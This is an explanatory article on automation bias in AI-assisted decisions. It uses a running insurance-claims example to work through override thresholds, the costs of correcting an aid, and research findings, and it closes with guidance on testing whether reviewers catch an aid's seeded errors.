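# Automation bias and reliance on AI decision support: closing cases too early and missing warranted corrections

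## What automation bias is and the terms for describing it

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over contrary evidence, or to not look for evidence because an automated system gave no warning. Psychologists described it in the 1990s while studying how pilots use cockpit computers. Researchers have since looked for it in medicine, law and public administration, where a person often makes the final decision after seeing a computer's advice.

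In an invented example of automation bias, a reviewer at an insurance company decides claims for water damage after a computer system recommends "pay" or "refuse" for each one. For one claim, the system recommends paying for a ruined kitchen floor. One of the claim's four documents, a plumber's report, dates the leak to a month before the policy began. The reviewer glances at the claim form and approves the payment without opening the plumber's report. The reviewer handles 1,000 such claims, and the system is wrong on 50 of them.

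The system is an *AI aid*, which means it recommends a decision but a person makes it. Approving the claim was *adherence*, which means deciding as the aid recommends, whether or not it is right. Refusing the claim would have been an *override*, and specifically a *warranted override*, which is one justified by the evidence available to the reviewer, given the consequences of each possible mistake.

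The reviewer went wrong before the decision, by stopping reading too early. *Premature closure* means ending the examination of a case while a remaining check was still worth the effort. It usually leaves no trace. If the plumber's report had supported the claim, the payment would have been correct even though the reviewer never opened the file. Stopping early is also easier. Approving a claim takes one click, while refusing it takes reading time, a written justification and perhaps an argument with the customer or a supervisor. The *cost of correction* is the time, effort, justification and exposure to blame that an override requires and adherence does not.

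The insurer wants its reviewer to have *discrimination*, the ability to tell the aid's right recommendations from its wrong ones. A reviewer who refuses every tenth claim as a rule will often override the aid but has no discrimination. The insurer could measure this with a *seeded error*, a wrong recommendation deliberately placed in a case whose true answer is known. The file may hold photographs, letters and a table of past claims. Each kind of input is a *modality*, and the contradiction may appear in only one of them. If the mistaken payment comes to light, the manager may blame the reviewer entirely while the reviewer feels that the computer decided. *Responsibility calibration* is how well the responsibility a person feels, or that others assign to them, matches the influence their own judgement had on the outcome.

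### The four outcomes of a decision with an aid

A decision aid can be right or wrong, and the person using it can follow or override its advice. The two good outcomes are following right advice and overriding wrong advice. Automation bias produces the error of following wrong advice. Overriding right advice is also an error, which an office that worries only about excessive trust will tend to forget.

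An example with three imaginary reviewers shows why all four counts are necessary. Each reviews the same 1,000 claims, and the aid's recommendation is wrong for 50 of them. The first reviewer overrides the aid 40 times, each time correcting a wrong recommendation. The second also overrides it 40 times but picks the claims at random. The third never overrides it. Reviewers can only pay or refuse a claim, so overriding a correct recommendation always produces a wrong decision.

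| Reviewer | Right advice followed | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Agreement with the aid | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides on good grounds | 950 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 96% | 990 |
| Overrides at random | 912 | 38 | 48 | 2 | 96% | 914 |
| Never overrides | 950 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 950 |

The first two reviewers agree with the aid equally often, but the first makes 10 mistakes and the second makes 86. The third agrees every time and makes fewer mistakes than the second. Following a good aid is usually right, so a high rate of agreement does not by itself show over-reliance. It also does not show whether the aid influenced the reviewer, because the log looks the same whether a reviewer read every page and independently concluded "pay" or read nothing and accepted the aid's answer.

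### Errors of commission and errors of omission

The kitchen-floor payment was an error of commission. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on several years of work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, defines such errors as following an automated directive without verifying it against other available information, or despite contrary indications. An error of omission happens when people fail to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it. Suppose the claims aid also flags suspected fraud. A reviewer who never looks at an altered invoice because the aid didn't flag it makes an error of omission.

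The two kinds are easy to tell apart in a cockpit, where an alarm either sounds or stays silent. They are harder to tell apart when an aid makes a recommendation on every case, because a recommendation to pay also implies that the file contains no reason to refuse it.

Skitka measured both in one experiment. Eighty students worked at a simulated flight task, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched a map and gauges for 100 events that each required a button press. Half the students had an automated aid that announced the events and gave instructions for responding. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had warned these students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate.

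Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 2.44. People overlook some events even without a computer's help, so only the difference between the groups can be attributed to the aid. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six. These commission errors can't be compared with the unaided group, because those students received no instructions from the aid.

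The same students nevertheless did better overall than the unaided group, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events compared with 83.68. The aid was right on 88, so it helped the students, but their own checking added almost nothing to what they would have scored by always following it. They were doing a simple task for about an hour, so these figures can't be used to estimate a trained professional's error rate.

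### From the cockpit to language models

The concept of automation bias grew out of disappointment with automation in aviation. Airlines and regulators had put more and more flight tasks under computer control to reduce human error, but Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues argued that the new aids also created new opportunities for error. Later experiments with professional pilots supported this argument. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) of pilots dealing with ice on the wings or tail. Accurate advice from decision aids considerably increased the number of correct responses. When the advice was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, mainly because they followed the recommendation even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

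Medicine adopted the idea as clinical decision support spread. This software proposes a diagnosis or treatment, or warns of a dangerous prescription. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, cite a much larger case from bookkeeping. The British Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system while 736 of the people who ran its branches were wrongly prosecuted. Users accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence of error, and even though it was improbable that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft. The system involved no AI. The case is also harder to interpret than an experiment. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who calls it a gross failure of management, and an institution may defend its computer system for reasons that have little to do with anyone's attention.

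Research on current AI is more recent. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies from 2015 to 2025 with a total of 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often do not improve their decisions, and that overly technical or overly simple explanations can strengthen misplaced trust.

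That conclusion is relevant to large language models, programs trained on text that answer in prose, because they can attach a fluent explanation to any recommendation. A claims aid built on one might show "pay" above a summary of the four documents. If the summary omits the plumber's date, a reviewer who reads only the summary makes both kinds of error at once, missing what the aid left out and acting on what it recommended. The terms from the cockpit studies fit this case well enough, but we can't assume the studies' error rates apply, because reading a gauge that contradicts an alarm takes a second, while reading a plumber's report takes several minutes.

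### Complacency, anchoring and algorithm aversion

*Complacency* is insufficient monitoring and checking of an automated system. Researchers disagree about whether it is distinct from automation bias. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues attribute errors to automation bias when the system gives incorrect advice and to complacency when it gives none. Under that distinction, no error of omission counts as automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, regard the two as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably for simplicity.

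In a real office, an investigator would find complacency in where a reviewer looks and automation bias in what the reviewer decides. A reviewer can be complacent for months without making an error, as long as the aid happens to be right. Automation bias shows when the aid is wrong or silent and the reviewer goes along with it.

*Anchoring* is the pull of a first figure or suggestion on a later judgement, whatever its source. A reviewer who sees an estimate of $9,000 before assessing the damage will tend to settle closer to $9,000, and might do the same if a colleague had written the number on the file. An experimenter can separate anchoring from automation bias by presenting the same advice to some reviewers as the aid's output and to others as a colleague's. Any influence on the second group is anchoring or ordinary deference to advice, and only the difference between the groups is due to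 the machine. Anchoring is a poor explanation of most omissions, because in those cases the screen shows nothing to anchor on.

*Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to use automated advice even when it is good. Romeo and Conti treat it as the counterpart of automation bias, with both being forms of trust that does not match what the system can do. Kahn and colleagues give an example of harm from a bias against automation in the US Navy's use of AEGIS, a combat system. In the table above, aversion adds to the cases where right advice is overridden, and automation bias adds to those where wrong advice is followed. An insurer that only makes its reviewers more suspicious may just have them follow less wrong advice and override more right advice.

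### Why people go along with wrong advice

Researchers have proposed three main causes of automation bias: people save effort where they can, they believe the machine's analysis is better than their own, and they treat the machine as a teammate and do less because it is doing some of the work. The evidence for these causes is very uneven.

Saving effort is the best-supported explanation. Manzey and colleagues had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system in which an aid diagnosed faults. The students could verify each diagnosis by calling up readings with a mouse click. When a fault was simple or moderately complex, they checked almost everything they needed to. They checked less when verification also required time-consuming interventions in the system, and the decline was largest among those using the most automated version of the aid. Romeo and Conti report the same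 pattern from an earlier review, with undue trust in automation increasing as the automation becomes harder to verify.

The number of clicks and minutes people spend checking explains only part of the problem. In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had responded to a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Of the eleven students who had followed the wrong advice, six had not checked everything they needed to, four had opened all the necessary readings but could not correctly report what they had seen, and one knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway. Eleven people is a small sample, but the four matter to anyone who audits a claims office, because an auditor relying on a log of opened documents would have judged them diligent.

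That single student is also evidence against the second cause, at least in its simple form. If people thought the machine was the better analyst, they should side with it when they see the conflicting evidence. Skitka tested this with written scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear power plant. In each, a computer and a set of gauges gave conflicting information, and participants were told how reliable each source was. She scored choices from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). The averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04, so participants showed no overall preference for the computer. In the car and power-plant scenarios, they tended to follow whichever source recommended action, so some errors of commission may reflect a preference for action and have little to do with machines.

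These choices were hypothetical, and people were told the reliabilities, which they seldom are at work. Belief in the machine may still matter earlier, by persuading people that they don't need to look. In Skitka's flight experiment, students who made more commission errors were also more likely to say that the aid had made them more accurate (a correlation of 0.59). However, she asked them afterwards, and people who have relied on an aid have a reason to speak well of it. On average, the students also underestimated the aid, thinking it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

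The team explanation draws on research on social loafing, the tendency to exert less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as people working alone. In her own study, students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66). She also compared 48 pairs with 48 individuals and found that a second person reduced neither kind of error, though the second member of each pair had to solve arithmetic problems at the same time. These findings are compatible with loafing, but none of them directly tests whether people make less effort when working with a machine, as they do with a colleague. Of the three causes, researchers have studied this one the least.

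Experience with the aid plays a part in all of them. In a study by Manzey and colleagues, students who had already seen the aid fail once were less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Two of those 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen a failure. The researchers had also expected a long run of correct advice to make people careless, because skipping a check without consequence encourages them to skip more. Trust did rise with each success, but students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses in a row were no more likely to accept the wrong one than students who had seen five.

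## When a correction is warranted and what it costs the person making it

Reviewers are seldom certain that the aid is wrong when they override it. How much doubt justifies an override depends on the harm that would come from wrongly accepting or wrongly overriding the aid, and on the effort of making the correction. A short calculation gives that threshold and shows why a reviewer and an employer can set it at very different levels.

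### The override rule

Let *p* be the probability that the aid's recommendation is wrong, given what the reviewer knows about the claim. *A* is the loss from following wrong advice, *B* is the loss from overriding right advice, and *c* is the cost of correction. Following the aid does harm only when its advice is wrong, so the expected loss is *pA*. Overriding costs *c* every time, plus *B* whenever the advice was right, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*B* + *c*. Overriding is better when *pA* is the larger of the two, and collecting the terms in *p* gives the override rule:

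*p* > (*B* + *c*) / (*A* + *B*)

Suppose the insurer loses 100 when its reviewer follows a wrong recommendation to pay, and 20 when the reviewer refuses a claim that the aid correctly recommended paying. Only the proportions matter, so the unit can be anything. If a correction costs nothing, the threshold is 20/120, or about 17%. If it costs 10, the threshold rises to 30/120, or 25%. A reviewer who sees a 20% chance that the aid is wrong should therefore refuse the claim in the first case and pay it in the second.

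Both thresholds are well below half because a wrong payment is assumed to cost five times as much as a wrong refusal, so a reviewer will sometimes be right to override advice that is probably correct. When the aid recommends "refuse", the two losses swap places, and with *c* at 10 the threshold becomes 110/120, or 92%. The customer would presumably assign a larger loss to a wrongful refusal than the insurer does, and the rule doesn't determine whose losses should count.

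The aid in the example is wrong on 5% of claims, which is below all of these thresholds, so a reviewer with no particular reason to doubt a claim should follow the aid. An override needs evidence about that claim. To raise the probability of error from 5% to 25%, the evidence must be more than six times as likely to appear when the aid is wrong as when it is right. The plumber's report on the kitchen floor easily meets that standard, but a vague feeling about the customer's handwriting does not.

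The rule also assumes that the decision replacing wrong advice is right. That must be true when the only options are "pay" and "refuse". But if the aid recommends an amount, such as $9,000, a reviewer may correctly judge it too high and then choose another wrong figure. Suppose the replacement is right only half the time, and a wrong replacement does as much harm as the original error. The benefit of overriding then halves, and with *c* at 10 the threshold rises from 25% to 43% (30/70). A reviewer who can tell that a figure is wrong but not what it should be should usually pass the claim to a colleague who can, if the office allows it.

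### Private and organisational costs

The losses so far have all been the insurer's. A salaried reviewer bears only part of them, perhaps through an annual appraisal, but does all the reading and writing a correction requires. If the reviewer bears a tenth of the losses and the whole of *c*, following wrong advice costs the reviewer 10, overriding right advice costs 2, and correcting still costs 10. The threshold is then 12/12, or 100%, so the reviewer gains nothing by correcting an error even when certain of it.

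| Share of the losses borne by the person deciding | Cost of correction | Override when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 17% |
| All | 10 | 25% |
| Half | 10 | 33% |
| A tenth | 2 | 33% |
| A tenth | 10 | 100% |

Cutting the reviewer's share of the losses to a tenth has the same effect as multiplying the cost of correction by ten, so small nuisances matter much more to the reviewer than to the insurer. Reducing *c* from 10 to 2 lowers the insurer's own threshold only from 25% to 18%, but it moves the reviewer from never correcting anything to correcting at 33%. Real reviewers also have a conscience and some professional pride, which act like a larger share of the losses. An insurer that relies on these is asking its staff to bear the cost of correcting the aid themselves.

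Some losses from overriding a recommendation occur only if the override turns out to be mistaken. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) presents a mathematical model in which a person chooses between a safe and a risky option after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. The person suffers an extra personal loss if they take the risk against a "safe" recommendation and it goes badly. In the model, this loss makes people follow the recommendation more than is efficient. In the insurer's terms, it adds to *B*. If *c* is zero, an extra loss of 30 per mistaken override raises the threshold from 17% to 33% (50/150).

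Paperwork and blame therefore deter different reviewers. The fear of being blamed for a mistaken override fades as a reviewer becomes surer that the aid is wrong, and it can never raise the confidence needed to override to 100%. A twenty-minute form takes just as long however sure the reviewer is, so it can deter even someone who is certain.

Bail decisions give some evidence that recommendations affect how much blame people expect for a mistake. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases. Judges may expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it. But they may also have followed the recommendations because they thought they were sound, so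 the increase doesn't establish that blame was the reason.

### The value of one more check

The override rule uses the current probability of error, but a reviewer can usually change that probability by looking further. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the aid is wrong about a claim, and the reviewer has one document left to open. If the aid is wrong, the document has an 80% chance of revealing the error, and it never indicates an error when the aid is right. The cost of correction is 10.

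Without the check, the reviewer follows the aid and the expected loss is 5. With it, the reviewer finds an error on 4% of such claims (5% × 80%) and spends 10 correcting each one instead of losing 100. The check is therefore worth 3.6 per claim (4% × 90). Stopping before reading the document is premature closure if reading it costs less than 3.6, and the right decision if it costs more, even on the claims where the document would have exposed an error.

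Suppose reading the document costs 2 per claim. Over 1,000 claims, the reviewer spends 2,000 and saves 3,600. The document changes nothing on 960 of those claims, which may be why a worthwhile check can feel like a waste of time to the reviewer.

False alarms quickly reduce the value of checking the document. If it also casts doubt on 10% of the claims that the aid judged correctly, the reviewer gets 135 alarms in 1,000 claims, of which 40 are real. An alarm then means a 30% chance of error, which is just enough to justify an override. But each override of the 95 good recommendations loses 30, so the value of the check falls from 3.6 to 0.75. With false alarms on 20% of correct recommendations, the chance of error after an alarm is only 17%. The reviewer should then follow the aid whatever the document contains, so reading it has no value.

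The same is true of a check whose result the reviewer would not act on. For the reviewer who bears a tenth of the losses, exposing an error saves 10 and correcting it costs 10, so the check is worth nothing even if it takes no time. A manager who sees unopened documents might conclude that the reviewer is careless, when the cause is the form the reviewer would have to fill in after finding an error.

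Checks are also worth more on some parts of a file than on others. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, worked out which parts of a complex document a person should examine after an AI has assessed all of them. Under a simple linear model, the value of having a person check one part is how much human judgements of that part vary in ways the AI's assessment does not predict, multiplied by how strongly this unexplained variation bears on the final outcome.

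A large gap between the AI's assessment and a person's is therefore no reason in itself to check. If the claims aid overestimates every repair bill by 10%, the insurer can scale them all down without anyone checking individual claims. If it gives nearly every claim the same low fraud score while the true risk varies widely, a person checking the claims has many errors to find.

Tan and colleagues tried the method on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They divided reviewing into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. Human judgements on three well-chosen aspects, combined with the AI's assessments, predicted a paper's average score almost as well as human judgements on all ten, with an average error within 0.013 points. Choosing aspects only by their importance, or only by how far the AI and people disagreed, worked much worse. The researchers used a language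 model to extract the human judgements from existing reviews rather than having reviewers work this way, and they warn that this probably makes the results look better than they would be in practice.

### Why the outcome is the wrong test

Whether an override is warranted depends on what is known when the reviewer makes it, not on whether the aid turns out to be right. Suppose that on each of 100 claims, the evidence gives a 30% chance that the aid is wrong. Following the aid on all of them loses 3,000. Overriding it on all of them loses 1,400 on the 70 claims where the aid was right, plus 1,000 for the work of correction, for a total of 2,400. Overriding is the better policy, even though 70 of the 100 overrides will turn out to be mistakes. An auditor who counted those mistakes against the reviewer would punish good decisions, and the reviewer would soon stop making warranted overrides.

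An unwarranted correction can also turn out to be right by luck. The reviewer who overrode 40 claims at random corrected two wrong recommendations, but neither correction was warranted. Outcomes are still useful when there are many of them. If a reviewer claims to override when there is a 30% chance that the recommendation is wrong, and only 5% of several hundred overrides turn out to be right, that reviewer is judging the evidence poorly.

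Whether a correction is warranted depends on all the evidence within the reviewer's reach, including documents the reviewer did not open. Otherwise, a reviewer who read less would have fewer corrections to make. The plumber's report counts because it was in the file and took a few minutes to read. If the plumber had sent it a week after the payment, following the aid would have been correct at the time, even though the insurer would have lost the same money.

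### Whether extra work deters corrections

The calculations predict that people will correct an aid less often when correcting takes more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant examined ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure for one year and one category of emissions, "according to the AI", and the participant had to judge whether it was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on such tables.

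They varied three things independently, which produced eight groups:

- Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. The other half only had to mark it as incorrect.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate 10%.

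The researchers scored everyone on the remaining seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

Participants who had to type a figure made fewer corrections. They accepted more of the wrong suggestions, as predicted, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% (p = 0.028). After adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent, accuracy was the same in both groups, but the difference in corrections remained. The researchers describe the effect on error reporting as a weak tendency.

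The override rule predicts this result. When a correction takes more effort, people keep the overrides they are surest of and drop the doubtful ones, some of which would have been right. Here, enough of the dropped overrides were wrong that accuracy did not suffer. Some people may also have discovered, while looking for the correct figure, that the suggestion was right. But accuracy counts a missed error and a needless correction equally. An insurer that loses five times as much from a missed error could be worse off after the same change in behaviour.

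Beck and colleagues suggest that organisations wanting to avoid the effect split the work, so that one group judges whether suggestions are correct and another fixes those that are not. Flagging an error then creates no extra work for the person who flags it.

The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on corrections. It was small, with an expected value of 7.5 pence for a participant with an average chance of winning, about 4% of the basic pay. The researchers also suggest that people may already have been doing their best at a difficult task. The pattern of errors supports this, since more money does not help people who cannot recognise an error. Participants caught 82% of suggestions that contained a misspelt or invented number and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. On one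 table, where the suggestion was right but seeing this required specialist knowledge, 21% judged it correctly.

Whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong also made no difference. This seems to conflict with Manzey and colleagues' finding that students who had seen their aid fail were less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. But an early error can put people on guard only if they notice it, and many of Beck's participants may have missed the early errors.

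Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half made more corrections, including more needless ones, but were more accurate overall because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions. This is a correlation, and it comes from a task in which more than half the scored suggestions were wrong. The claims aid is wrong on one claim in twenty, so a readiness to reject its suggestions would do much less good and could easily do harm.

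Beck and colleagues published the study in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026. The participants were online workers doing a short task, and no group worked without AI suggestions. The extra work was typing a single number. Beck and colleagues leave open whether a loan officer rejects fewer recommendations when each rejection requires a written justification.

### Overreliance as a choice about effort

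In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) had already proposed a general theory in which overreliance is a choice that depends on the effort involved. People can do the task themselves, verify the AI's answer or just accept it, and they tend to pick whichever offers the most benefit for the effort. Some researchers had instead concluded that overreliance is simply how minds work, because earlier experiments found that people go along with a wrong AI as often when it explains itself as when it doesn't. Under Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory, an explanation helps only if it makes the AI's answer easier to verify. If reading the explanation takes as long as doing the task, people have no reason to read it.

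Five experiments tested the theory by asking a total of 731 participants to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations did not change overreliance, as in the earlier research. In harder mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, people who received explanations followed wrong answers less often than people who received only the answers. Explanations that were easier to check reduced overreliance further. In a study of 114 people, a larger payment for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

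Differences in how likely a check was to expose an error may explain why the result on payment seems to contradict Beck and colleagues. A reward increases what a person gains by exposing an error, but the expected gain from checking is that amount multiplied by the chance that the check will expose the error. Anyone can follow a route through a maze and see whether it reaches the exit, whereas most people could not find the mistake in the hardest emissions tables however long they looked. The payments also differed, since Beck's participants had to beat 90% of the others to receive anything. Neither study varied both the reward and the difficulty of checking in a way that would separate these explanations.

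For the claims office, the theory implies that a summary such as "all four documents support payment" is of little use as an explanation, because the reviewer must read all four to verify it. A link to the line in the plumber's report that gives the date of the leak takes seconds to check.

Other evidence fits the theory less well. If people weigh costs against benefits, they should check more carefully when more is at stake. Doubling both *A* and *B* in the insurer's example while leaving *c* at 10 lowers the threshold from 25% to 21%. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants facing higher stakes did take longer over their decisions, but they tended to be worse at resisting wrong AI advice than participants facing low stakes. That second result was a trend with a medium-sized effect, so it may not hold up. Still, it is a reason not to treat time spent on a decision as proof of scrutiny.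 People anxious about a decision might spend the extra time persuading themselves that the machine is right.

The theory also does not easily explain why Manzey's four students opened all the necessary readings but could not report them correctly. It explains much better why someone would leave a document unopened than why someone would open it and not take it in.

### Time pressure

Under a deadline, each check costs more because it takes time from the next claim. Reading the document that was worth 3.6 and cost 2 on a quiet day may cost 5 when forty claims are waiting. A reviewer who then leaves it unread is making the best use of too little time, not closing the case prematurely. A manager who wants fewer missed errors has to change the workload.

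In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants made pathology assessments with AI advice, both with and without time pressure. The researchers measured how far each person moved from their own estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). The average was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). This increase is modest, and because the scale includes movement towards both correct and incorrect advice, it does not show how many additional errors the participants missed.

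Many researchers regard it as settled that time pressure increases reliance on AI tools. *Offloading Score* (2026) uses this effect to validate a new measure of reliance. Twenty people had one hour for a programming task and twenty had four hours, on the assumption that a valid measure should give the one-hour group higher scores. Such a result can support the measure, but citing it as further evidence about time pressure would be circular.

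Not all findings agree. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which concerns emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation when they had more time. Changing a decision takes effort, so a person in a hurry may keep their first one. Time pressure would then favour whichever answer the person already has. But deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation cannot be the whole explanation, because the pathology study also measured movement away from people's own estimates and found the opposite.

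Another experiment in the same paper compared advice given before people had made a decision with advice given afterwards. Under time pressure, people answered faster and with similar accuracy when the advice came first. In an emergency department that speed could be worth having, even if early advice leaves the doctor with no independent first opinion to compare with the machine's.

### Requiring a written reason for overrides

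An office can require staff to give a written reason when they override the aid but not when they follow it. The override rule counts against this requirement, because it adds to the work of correcting the aid but not to the work of following it. That raises the threshold for making a correction, most of all for the people who bear the smallest share of the losses. Beck and colleagues found that having to type one number was enough to reduce corrections, and writing a paragraph that a supervisor will read is a heavier burden.

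The case in favour is that many overrides make decisions worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations, and that most of them made overrides no better than random ones. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites several older studies in which people's adjustments to an algorithm's forecasts often made the forecasts worse. In the insurer's example, overriding a randomly chosen recommendation to pay loses 24 more on average than following it, including the 10 for the correction itself, so a rule that stopped such overrides would soon save more than it cost.

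The requirement should deter bad overrides more than good ones, and there is some reason to hope it does. A reviewer who has read the plumber's report can write "leak predates policy" in ten seconds, while a reviewer with only a hunch will struggle to fill the box. The overrides with the best evidence are then the easiest to make. But some good evidence is hard to put into words, such as an experienced reviewer's sense that a set of photographs does not show the damage the customer describes. Staff can also learn a stock phrase that gets any override past a supervisor, and the requirement then takes time without screening out bad overrides.

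The value of overrides also varies by the type of case. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override a computer's demand forecasts. On average, their overrides did harm. The results suggested that merchants had more of an advantage over the computer on products with little historical data. Requiring a reason for every override would discourage the useful ones along with the harmful ones. An insurer could waive that requirement for new kinds of policy, where its decision aid has data on few claims, and keep it for routine ones.

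The office could also ask reviewers for a reason whether they follow the aid or overrule it. If following the aid also costs *c*, the two costs cancel and the threshold returns to 17%. Writing reasons for all 1,000 claims would be a lot of work, but the costs cancel equally well if the office asks for reasons on a random tenth of all decisions. The reviewer would then write about 100 reasons, and most of them would explain why a claim deserved to be paid. Those would be hard to write for anyone who had not opened the file.

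## How to test whether people catch an AI aid's errors

The insurer's decision log shows which recommendations its reviewers followed, but not which of them were wrong. To find out how many errors get through, the insurer has to give reviewers claims whose right answer it already knows and attach wrong recommendations to some of them. How it sets up this test can make reviewers look much better or worse at catching errors than they are at work.

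### Choosing cases with a known answer

Someone who has not seen the aid's advice should establish the right answer to each case. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment on used-car prices, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had three automotive experts judge each price without seeing the AI's advice or the sales website's own rating. The insurer could ask two senior assessors to judge each claim from the full file and drop the claims on which they disagree. Dropping these claims makes the answers more reliable but removes many of the hardest cases, so reviewers will probably catch more errors in the test than at work.

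Old claims with a decision already on file are cheaper, but the recorded decisions can mislead. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, looked for three such problems in medical studies, and each has an equivalent in insurance:

- Partial verification means that only some cases ever get a definite answer. An insurer mostly investigates claims that already look suspicious, so it has few proven examples of fraud that looked ordinary.
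- Spectrum bias means that the test cases differ from those people normally see. A test built from investigated claims would contain too many strange ones.
- Incorporation bias means that the advice being tested helped to determine the "right" answer. If the original reviewer followed a wrong recommendation, the file records that error as the truth, and the test would mark down anyone who corrected it.

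### Seeding the errors

Seeded errors should resemble the ones the aid makes. Beck and colleagues' participants caught invented numbers far more often than breaches of the accounting rules, so an insurer that seeded only invented numbers would greatly overestimate how well its staff catch the aid's errors. The insurer can also use the aid's real mistakes, though collecting enough of them takes time if the aid is wrong on only one claim in twenty. In either case, the file must contain evidence against the wrong recommendation. Otherwise, following the aid is the right decision on the evidence, but the test would count it as a missed error.

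The number of errors to include is harder to choose. If the aid is wrong on 5% of claims, as it is at work, a reviewer has to decide 400 claims to meet 20 errors, which takes 40 hours at six minutes a claim. If the aid is wrong on half the claims, meeting 20 errors takes four hours. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used the higher error rate. Its AI could tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones with 86% accuracy, but each participant saw 16 reviews selected so that the AI was wrong on eight.

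Raising the error rate probably makes reviewers look more vigilant than they are, because people who keep meeting errors have good reason to check more carefully than they would at work. But a realistic rate may produce too few errors for the insurer to learn anything. If one group overrides 44% of wrong advice and another overrides 30%, the insurer needs about 190 decisions on wrong advice from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a 5% error rate, that takes about 3,800 claims per group, compared with 760 at 25%. The insurer would actually need more, because decisions by the same reviewer tend to be similar. One compromise is to run most of the test at a raised rate and a smaller part at 5%, to see whether reviewers behave differently.

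An insurer can also seed errors in live work, but a test on copies of closed files can't cause a wrong payment.

### The first failure

The first wrong recommendation after a run of good ones is the most informative error in the test, because reviewers have so far only seen the aid succeed. Once they catch an error, they know what the aid's failures look like and may read later files with more suspicion. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites earlier studies in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people rely on it less afterwards. Students in a study by Manzey and colleagues were also less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis if they had already seen the aid fail. If a test averages the first error with nine later ones, the result mostly reflects how people behave when they already know the aid can be wrong.

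Each person can experience the aid's first failure only once, so giving each person more claims won't make the estimated miss rate for that failure more precise. With 40 people, a miss rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 250 people. Few insurers have that many reviewers, and reviewers who have used the aid for months have probably already caught it in a mistake. The best time to measure how often people miss the first failure is therefore when the insurer introduces the aid or hires new staff.

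The insurer should decide where in the sequence of claims the aid's first error appears. If errors occurred at random on 5% of claims, more than a third of reviewers would see none in their first 20. The insurer should also use different claims for different reviewers' first errors. Otherwise, it won't know whether reviewers missed the error because they trusted the aid or because that claim was difficult.

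Telling reviewers how they did after each claim would reveal the first error even to those who missed it. Schemmer and colleagues gave participants feedback on two practice tasks and none during the 16 that counted. Withholding feedback suits a test of claims work, where reviewers seldom hear that a payment was mistaken. It would suit sales forecasting less well, because forecasters normally find out within days whether the computer was right, and the test would leave out what they learn from that.

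### Fixing the advice and recruiting the real users

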